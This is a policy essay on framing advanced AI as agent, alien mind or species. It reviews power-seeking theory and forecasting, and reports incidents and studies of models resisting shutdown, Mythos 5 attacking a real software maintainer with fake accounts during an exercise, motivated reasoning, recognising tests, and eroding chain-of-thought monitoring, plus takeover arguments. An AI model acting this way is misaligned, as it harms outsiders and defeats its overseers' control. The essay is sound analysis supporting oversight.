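Suppose a machine can either accept being switched off or stay on and choose among three other endings, A, B and C. Suppose also that it always makes the best choice for its goal, and that it is so patient that only the ending counts. It will accept being switched off only if it ranks "off" above A, B and C. There are 24 ways to rank the four endings, and "off" comes first in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, staying on is better. With *n* other endings, the share of rankings that favour staying on is *n* / (*n* + 1).

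Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and each state brings a reward. Roughly, they defined the power of a state as the best result the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They proved that if one action leaves open a copy of all the options that another would, plus some more, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" means that if the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the action with more options does better under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other action does. A companion result for very patient agents covers cases like the off switch.

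The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, that it can see the full state of a finite environment, and that the environment has the right symmetries. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the first assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers many imperfect ways of choosing. Both papers count possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. A developer who trains the machine to rank "off" first has produced one of the six exceptions, however many other rankings exist. Turner has since worried that the 2021 paper misleads people into treating optimal policies as a guide to what training will produce.

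Philosophers have found further gaps. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asked what a rational agent would then tend to choose. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and keep more choices available later. He did not find a tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include gaining resources, and he concluded that the result supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad added that proving power is useful to agents with many different goals does not prove that they will pursue it, or that they will pursue it so far that they disempower humanity.

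These objections seriously weaken the claim that mathematics alone shows AI will seek power. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because he deliberately avoids relying on idealised maximisers. His defenders can also say that real goals, though not random, can still make power useful, since companies train AI for jobs such as running a business or defending a network, where access and resources nearly always help. Experiments are needed to find out whether training then teaches systems to grab them.

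Some of the experiments test whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2025) found in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled a shutdown script to continue solving maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) found in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped doing this once they told it that shutdown took priority. Gemini had therefore probably resisted shutdown only to finish its task.

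### How long AI can work alone

There is more quantitative data on task length, the third part of agency, than on the other parts. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt them. It fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Task length here means the human's working time, so an AI with a one-week horizon may finish a one-week task in an hour. It will fail about half the tasks of that length.

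METR published its latest update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a time horizon of about one working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

The one-week figure is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so a government that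 plans years ahead can tolerate that error.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor also does not represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

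The numbers also describe work in which someone can check the answer. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A system like this can work through a long job with a clear end point and still be poor at deciding which job is worth doing.

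### The incidents of 2026

In a hacking exercise in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

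Nobody had given the model the goal of deceiving a stranger, but it adopted that goal as a means to an end that people had assigned. This fits the pattern Omohundro described and supports part of the argument for shared intermediate goals. It is much weaker evidence that the model had a lasting goal of its own, a question that AISI's later experiments address.

During long tasks, AI systems summarise their work from time to time and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it still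 attacked in every run they observed, even after sixteen additions. When they added an explicit section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that the evidence clearly did not support, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was finishing the task, though they admit that this is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already identified the same weakness, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also blamed operational security failures. These would have mattered less with a better-behaved model, but people could have fixed them without one.

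The AISI team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model is well aligned. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, and a more capable model may overcome those. OpenAI's later models had higher rates. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better and mostly gave the right reasons for stopping. However, they were also far more likely to recognise that someone might be testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment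 and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked because it thought the victims were imaginary, since its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The milder incidents may be more typical. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data and browsing. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and their real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

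Researchers have also looked for behavior that would more strongly suggest a lasting hostile goal. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both now a year or more old.

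### A steady goal or a hot mess

Were the nine runs in July glimpses of one steady goal or nine separate accidents? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure the difference. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors in two. Bias is the part that is the same every time, and variance is the scatter around it:

error = bias² + variance

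Incoherence here means variance divided by error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, while one whose wrong answers have no consistent direction scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, across science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. This also held when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, so it was not only because hard questions take longer. In one family of models, the larger versions were more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second result was less clear. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

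The models tested, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, date from 2025 and worked on far shorter tasks than the latest models can handle. The July incident also exposes a limitation of the measure. If the 43 runs are treated as attempts at one task, and each run scores 1 if the model took an unsanctioned action and 0 if it did not, the average is 9/43, or about 0.21. The squared bias is then about 0.04 and the variance about 0.17, so incoherence comes to 0.79. Mythos 5 therefore counts as mostly incoherent, although in the worst run it worked through a series of steps towards a single end. Any misconduct that occurs in a share *p* of runs scores 1 − *p*, however purposeful it is.

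Still, the variation between runs counts against the ambitious claim about agency. A system with a lasting goal of its own should pursue it more consistently, unless it is waiting for a good opportunity or hiding the goal from testers. On present evidence, Mythos 5 seems to pursue assigned tasks with too little regard for anyone in the way.

The government can also use this variation to decide how much testing to demand. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, a single test will miss the problem 79% of the time. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, an auditor needs about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. These calculations hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is now doubtful.

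### Agency as a design choice

The government could also ask whether anyone needs to build agents at all. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could take the form of many services, such as translation, circuit design and software writing, each with a limited job and limited resources. Together they could do almost all intellectual work without any single system having goals in the wider world. That work includes developing new AI services, so in his view even recursive self-improvement does not require an agent.

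Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues made a more specific proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities, and it isn't trained to bring about any outcome. They suggest using it for research and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

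Such designs would weaken the argument for shared intermediate goals, because a system without goals has no reason to seek power. But it takes little to turn such a system into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly asks a question-answering system which action would best achieve some goal, then carries out the answer. A large enough collection of Drexler's services, connected by software that assigns the work, could also start to behave like one agent, even though no single service does.

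Developers also have a commercial reason to build agents. A company that needs software will pay more for a system that writes and tests it than for one that offers advice. A developer that sold only advice would therefore lose customers to its rivals unless a rule held them all to the same limit. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agents: many valuable tasks require planning, the most efficient training methods may produce agents, and planning may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it. Gwern Branwen had made much of this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), and also argued that a system that chooses its own actions can learn faster.

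But agency comes in degrees, and the government can limit some aspects of it without having to allow or ban agents altogether. It can limit how long a system runs before a person reviews the work, what it remembers between tasks, and which accounts and networks it can reach. Anthropic's decision about web access is a rule of this kind. It doesn't change the model's ability to plan, but it limits what the model can do to carry out its plans.

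### A checklist for a 2026 system

The table shows the five parts filled in for a leading model of late 2026 that works as an agent. No single model provides all the evidence, so some answers are based on Mythos 5 and others on GPT-6 Astra. The last column is for the case where the government is considering "allow on conditions".

| Part of agency | Answer in late 2026 | What it changes in the plan |
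|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes: Mythos 5 worked through many steps and looked for ways round obstacles | Limit what the system can reach, because a ban on one method leaves others open |
| Awareness of its situation | Considerable but uneven: newer Claude models often suspect an alignment test, while Mythos 5 rarely did | Do not rely on tests before release; monitor real use and make developers report how often a model recognises a test |
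| Length of task | About one working week at 50% success, on work with checkable answers; weaker where judgement matters | Require human review at fixed points in long jobs, and repeat the measurement every few months |
| Stability of goals | Often firm within a run and variable between runs; no good evidence of one aim across unrelated tasks | Require hundreds of repeated runs, and look for the same unwanted aim in different tasks |
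| Scope of goals | Apparently no wider than the assigned task, though the means can harm outsiders | Prepare first for accidents, with containment and clear liability; treat signs of wider aims as grounds for "halt" |

The two answers about goals matter most in choosing between "allow on conditions" and "halt", but they are also the least secure. They depend on how models behave in tests and what they write while reasoning, and a system with lasting goals might have a reason to hide those goals in both. An adviser could accept every entry in the table and still recommend "halt", arguing that the next generation will be better at hiding its goals. The government can partly address that concern by requiring developers to repeat the checklist at set stages of training, before each further increase in scale. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, systems at the end of a year will have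 about ten times the horizon of those the checklist covered at the start.

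## Check the comparisons with an alien mind and a new species

Calling an AI system an agent is a claim about its behaviour that testers can check. "Alien mind" and "new species" are harder to test because each term combines several claims, some well supported and others close to guesswork. An adviser could persuade the minister of a well-supported claim and then use the same term to introduce a weak one unnoticed.

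### Pachocki's alien mind and Hinton's alien beings

Pachocki's "alien mind" comparison is mainly about how AI systems are made. Training repeats one simple adjustment an enormous number of times, which has little in common with how a child grows up. He therefore thinks we can't assume the resulting system holds human principles or applies them to new cases as a person would. He distinguishes goal alignment, which means a system tries to do the task people set it, from value alignment, which means it keeps to broad principles such as honesty even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment worries him more in the long term.

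He finds weaknesses in both usual ways to train for it. Developers can reward a model for behaving well, but its conduct then depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did not manipulate people, but they broke other rules that they had been trained to follow in other situations. Developers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters in human writing, but further training on very hard goals can then teach it to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to fit the goal.

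Besides mandatory safety bars, Pachocki asks for voluntary slowdowns until those bars exist, and asks governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. He also wants to build an automated AI researcher to help with alignment. 董, in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, calls this using something people do not understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. This is a real difficulty, but people could still use an opaque researcher for any part of alignment where they can check the answer, just as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Pachocki's own account suggests that value alignment is the hardest part to check.

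Hinton means something else by "alien". He repeated the phrase "alien beings" in November, as Kennedy (2026) reported for Channel 4 News in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. But he has also called AIs "beings like us" and said he believes they are already conscious, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He apparently thinks AIs resemble people on the inside, and calls them alien because they are newcomers who might take over. If that happens, he told the *Guardian*, "you don't get a second chance", as Constantin reports. The government can plan for a takeover without deciding whether AI is conscious, since a system could seize control either way.

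Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* retells a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land on Earth sometime in the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they would still put great effort into making the landing go well. The argument is sound but limited. It shows that a government can be unsure about AI and still have good reason to prepare, and it requires no view about what AI is like on the inside.

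The alien comparison does not show how to prepare, and it leaves out a choice that people have in the running case. The aliens are coming whatever people do, but developers have not yet begun to train the next AI systems, and the government could stop them. People also cannot examine an early version of an alien fleet, as they can with AI. Ngo warns against applying the argument to tiny probabilities. He thinks that if the chance of an AI catastrophe were far below 1%, the field would probably need to clear up some basic confusions before starting practical safety work.

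### Four ways to be alien

"Beings like us" can be alien only if "alien" has more than one meaning. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several. It begins with *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's novel about a living ocean whose shapes scientists can catalogue but whose thoughts they never grasp. Slightly adapted for planners, the paper's distinctions give four claims: that AI is alien in its origin, its inner workings, its motives or its concepts.

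The claim about origin is half true, because the training process is unlike anything in biology but the training material is human. A language model first learns from an immense amount of text in which people describe promises, jokes and jealousy, which a visitor from another planet would know nothing about. Developers now follow this stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. As more of the training rewards results alone, human writing may have less influence on how a model reasons. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017, learned chess only by playing against itself, and some of its sacrifices looked strange to grandmasters. A government that wants to know how alien the next systems will be could therefore ask developers how much of the training rewards results alone.

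There is better evidence that a model's inner workings are alien, in the sense that nobody can follow them. Pachocki compares studying a model's interior to neuroscience, in which researchers understand many small mechanisms but not the whole. OpenAI watches for trouble mainly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can work out more without writing anything down.

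Calling such a system alien can make it sound harder to study and control than it is. Developers can copy a model, pause it and run it again with one fact changed, which no psychologist can do with a person. AISI's researchers did this after the July incident. 董 points out that people also choose the data and the objective and can switch the training off, and concludes that people may still be able to control a system that nobody can explain. That is correct, but an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, which depends on the monitoring that Pachocki says is getting weaker. Both men's points support requiring developers to keep a model's reasoning readable, and to pause if they no longer can.

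People disagree most about motives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah have proposed the persona selection model. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, a model first learns from human text to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If this account is complete, people can understand the assistant's goals and habits in roughly human terms. The rival view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the underlying model is itself an agent that only plays the part of the assistant, and its own goals could be "alien or inscrutable".

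If the persona is all there is, training that improves the character should improve behaviour widely, and a model told to play someone else should take on that character's aims. If another agent is playing the part, the same unwanted aim should show up under many characters. The July incident fits the persona view fairly well, because Mythos 5 kept finding convenient excuses to believe that its victim was not real, much as people make excuses when they badly want to finish something. But a hidden agent could have produced the same excuses.

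Talking with a model cannot settle the question either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Their warning applies to sinister text as well as friendly text. A model that writes about longing to escape may be drawing on the many stories about machines that long to escape. Even human-like motives would not guarantee safety, because the characters in human writing include swindlers and tyrants.

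Pierucci and colleagues mainly ask whether a model might use a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They call such a distinction a xeno-representation. Human languages also differ in the distinctions they make. For example, Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, but an English speaker can easily learn the difference, whereas no explanation could adequately convey a xeno-representation.

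Their formal argument compares two infinite collections: the possible descriptions, and the possible properties of a model's internal state. Every description is a finite string of letters, so all possible descriptions fit in a numbered list. Each property picks out a set of possible states. If the state can be any point in a continuous space, there are too many of these sets for any numbered list, so most properties have no description.

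A real model, however, has only finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With *N* states there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible properties, and in principle one could describe any of them by listing the states that have it. Ten states give 1,024 properties, and a large model has so many states that nobody could read most of the lists. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that most properties have no description short enough to use. The mathematics cannot show that trained models use any of these properties, and Pierucci and colleagues leave that question to experiments.

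Researchers could run the proposed experiments on a pattern without understanding it. They could locate it inside a model, record when it is active, switch it off and measure what changes. They have already done this with a pattern that people do understand. When they removed one direction in a model's internal activity, the model refused far fewer requests. Auditors who look only for faults with familiar names, such as deception, may miss others, so the government could also ask them to follow up unexplained patterns that tend to appear before bad behaviour. The mere possibility that a model has concepts people cannot conceive of is a poor reason for a halt, because it would apply equally to any large model, including those already in use.

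### A technology made from culture

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans would drop the word "mind" as well. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they group these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. These technologies work by summarising, which loses detail. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about wheat into one number. A large model does something similar with much of what people have written.

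On this view, one system can sound like a doctor and then like a poet because a library contains both. The view also raises questions that the comparison with an alien does not: who decides what goes into the summary, whether the people whose work it draws on get paid, and whether everyone's ideas will grow more alike if they all consult the same few models. In the running case, "proceed" could have these effects even if every new system did exactly what its users asked.

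The account explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than it explains what an AI agent does with it. Unlike a library, an agent can create fake accounts to put pressure on a stranger. Farrell and his co-authors also wrote it in early 2025, before systems could complete a week's work on their own or carry out the research projects that Pachocki describes.

They can reply that their list of cultural technologies includes bureaucracies. A tax office acts, and it can harm people in ways that none of its staff intended. Societies have spent centuries learning to restrain such bodies with audits, courts and rights of appeal. This is a good reply, but by making it they concede that some cultural technologies need restraining as actors, which is most of what the adviser worried about agents wanted to establish. That adviser and Farrell could agree to require every AI agent to have a named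 organisation that answers for what it does.

### The second species argument

Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to find an owl egg and raise the owl to help them. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait, and most of the flock flies off to search. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, which is difficult without one to practise on.

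The fable is persuasive about the order in which to do things. It offers no evidence that AI will be dangerous, because it relies on readers already knowing that owls eat small birds. Russell's "gorilla problem", from *Human Compatible* (2019), does not depend on a predator. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and what happens to gorillas now depends on what people decide. People harm them mostly by clearing forests, poaching and spreading disease, and seldom out of hatred. Mountain gorillas have recovered to a little over a thousand because people chose to protect them. This supports Russell's point as much as the losses do, because the gorillas had no say in either case.

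Ngo's version, the second species argument, replaces the animals with four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals.
3. By default, those goals will be misaligned with what people want.
4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future.

He gives reasons for each premise. Many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and a goal that a system learns in a small setting may grow in scope when the system moves to a larger one. Human wishes are complex, and developers' tools for shaping goals are inadequate. The fourth premise depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate politically.

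Taking each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, Ngo is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. Because all four have to hold, the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with made-up figures in his order of confidence, that they are 90%, 50%, 60% and 80%. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216,

or about 22%, although every premise is at least as likely to be true as false. If the second falls from 50% to 10%, the result is about 4%. With the 5% cut-off from the first section, that one change would be enough to turn "halt" into "proceed". The figure for a single generation of systems would be lower than the figure for AI in general, but it would be just as sensitive to the second premise.

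The evidence from 2026 only partly supports this premise, since Mythos 5 apparently had no aim beyond its assigned task. Carlsmith, whose six-step argument addresses similar questions, compares building agents more intelligent than people to playing with fire. He thinks this general picture is a reason for great caution but falls well short of proof.

### From intelligence to dominance

The gorilla comparison rests on the assumption that greater intelligence gave humans their power. Some scientists of human evolution think this overstates the role of individual brains. Fifty thousand years ago, people had brains much like those of today's engineers, but they could not have cleared a rainforest in a season. Since then, people have accumulated knowledge and learned to cooperate in very large numbers.

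The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local people prepared and ate safely, but they left out important steps in the preparation, weakened and died. Their intelligence did not make up for their lack of the knowledge that local people had built up over generations.

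Experiments also support this. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others.

If culture and cooperation made humans dominant, a single very intelligent machine might be no more powerful than a brilliant castaway. Ngo partly concedes this, writing that human success required a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. An intelligent AI system might lack that drive.

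Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems are unusually well equipped for culture. Models start with much of what people have written down, so they do not have to accumulate it again. An apprentice needs years to learn a trade, but every copy of a trained model has the same skills from the start. Copies can also work together, and Ngo lists coordination, along with intelligence and technology, among the ways AI could gain control. Hinton told the *Guardian* that people used to say rogue agents talking to one another were just science fiction, but that "it's all happened".

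This reply largely answers the objection about knowledge, but it doesn't fully address cooperation. Copies with the same skills may have different tasks, and if their goals come from those tasks, they have no particular reason to act together. Much human power also lies in arrangements that people maintain, such as banks honouring payments, soldiers following orders and technicians turning up at the power station. An AI system would have to win over, deceive or replace many of these people. It might manage that, especially if they have already handed much of the work to AI.

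A test score for intelligence is therefore a poor measure of how much power an AI system could gain. Planners would do better to track what the system is connected to, as well as how many copies run at once, whether they can exchange messages that nobody reads, what they remember between tasks, and which essential services could no longer run without them. The government could limit each of these under "allow on conditions", however intelligent the model is.

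### Whether AI evolves

Butler's letter of 1863 contained a different argument, in which machines become rivals through evolution without anyone designing them with dangerous goals. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the requirements for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must vary, their offspring must tend to inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. These requirements don't include having genes or even being alive, so AI could meet them.

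| Condition | Wolves in the wild | Dogs under a breeder | AI models under developers | AI that copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Developers try different designs, data and training | Copies alter themselves or one another |
| Inheritance | Genes | Genes | New models reuse the code, data and methods of earlier ones | Copies keep most of the original |
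| Differing success | Wolves that survive and breed leave more young | The breeder picks the parents | Developers and customers keep some models and drop others | Copies that obtain computers and escape deletion spread |

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI will meet the conditions and that this will be bad for people. Companies and armed forces compete, so those that give their AI more freedom and fewer scruples may get ahead, and others will have to copy them or lose. He expects this competition to favour, over many generations, systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He also doubts that the forces behind cooperation in nature will protect people. Animals help their relatives, but an AI system's nearest relatives are other AI systems. Partners trade favours while both have something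 to offer, and people may one day have little to offer that AI cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that meeting the minimal conditions is not enough reason to expect selfish AI. Dogs meet them too, but they became tamer than wolves because breeders planned ahead and chose the parents. The more an intelligent planner directs the selection, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness common among wild animals. Even a fiercely competitive market could favour docile AI, since few customers want a product that works against them.

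Domestication is a reassuring comparison, and it needs the same scrutiny as an alarming one. Breeders get the traits they select for, and sometimes others they did not want. People bred pugs for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers select models partly by how they do in safety tests, which could favour both models that behave well and models that recognise a test. That may partly explain why Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises.

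Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be gravely dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. They therefore disagree with him mainly about who will decide which systems continue to exist. Developers decide now, but if AI systems begin to design their successors, as Pachocki expects, human choice could become a formality long before any model copies itself in secret.

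This gives the government something specific to guard against. It can forbid systems that copy themselves or pay for their own computers, require developers to protect their models from theft, and insist that people make the real decisions about each successor. Competition between companies is a reason to apply these rules to all of them at once, but it isn't enough evidence to predict that the next generation of AI will have an instinct for survival.

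### Rivals, partners and neighbours

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, used to recommend the species comparison. In a 2024 talk, he proposed that people think of AI as "a new kind of digital species". Fudzilla reports that he argued the word "tools" understated AI's abilities, and that a better metaphor would help people contain the technology and keep humans at its centre. But in an August 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes, he urged developers to build AI for people and "not to be a digital person".

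By September 2026, Mustafa Suleyman was using the species comparison as a warning. Hunt (2026), in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*, reports that he told the BBC that any company which gives an AI system goals, funds and property of its own is "essentially seeding a new silicon species". He said this species would compete with people for resources, however much it cared about them. In an essay published the same week, he criticised Anthropic for teaching its model Claude human-like qualities and denied that AIs have "innate preferences or underlying motivations".

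These statements are consistent if the species is something that companies could create but haven't yet. The 2026 warning is more useful to a planner than the 2024 metaphor because it names conditions that a law could address. But Suleyman has a commercial interest, since Microsoft develops models that compete with Anthropic's. He is also too sure of the outcome. Companies already have objectives, money and assets. They compete with people for land and electricity and sometimes do serious harm, but they mostly operate under laws that people can change.

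Biology also offers examples other than conquest. In mutualism, both species benefit. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people break open the nest and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Other species live side by side because they use different resources, and many animals settle disputes by display, since even the winner of a fight may be injured. An AI system would have no use for food or pasture, but it would need electricity and computer chips, which people also want.

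Such arrangements can end when one side no longer needs the other. The honeyguide would lose its reason to cooperate if it could open nests by itself, and Butler's machines would lose theirs if they no longer needed people to repair them. A planner who hopes for mutualism should therefore ask what people will still be able to offer or withhold in ten years. A planner who expects conquest should ask what an AI system would gain from a conflict that it could not get more safely by trade.

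In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider the second question and arrive at nearly the opposite of the advice from Suleyman, who thinks owning property would turn AI into a rival. They argue that an AI system that owns nothing and that people can delete at any time has little to lose by attacking first, and that people who know this have reason to attack first themselves. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, they argue, both sides would have something to gain from peace, so property might keep a rival AI peaceful.

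Their argument applies only to systems with lasting goals of their own, because a system without them has nothing to bargain for. Since nobody has good evidence of such goals yet, the government has little to gain from granting AI systems property now. As one of its conditions, it could ban AI systems from owning money or assets, and reconsider if the evidence changes. Lifting the ban later would be much easier than taking property back from systems that had learned to use it.

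## List the range of possible outcomes

The comparisons point to very different outcomes, from software that follows instructions to a rival that takes over. It is safer for the government to list several outcomes and check each option against all of them than to plan only for the one experts think most likely. Expert forecasts differ by decades, and small changes in a question can change the answers.

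### How far experts disagree

The best-known large survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, which in 2023 polled 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

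The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. The answer was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks, though the two dates ought to be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of such forecasts, says that the second milestone also requires businesses to deploy the AI. But Grace's team told people to consider what was feasible, not what businesses would adopt, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that asking in a different way can move the date by 10 to 15 years even for a single milestone.

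Estimates of catastrophe changed with the wording too. When Grace's team asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways to reach the same result, so its answer should have been no higher. Under the 5% cut-off from the first section, the first estimate would leave the government undecided and the second would support a halt. Even so, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

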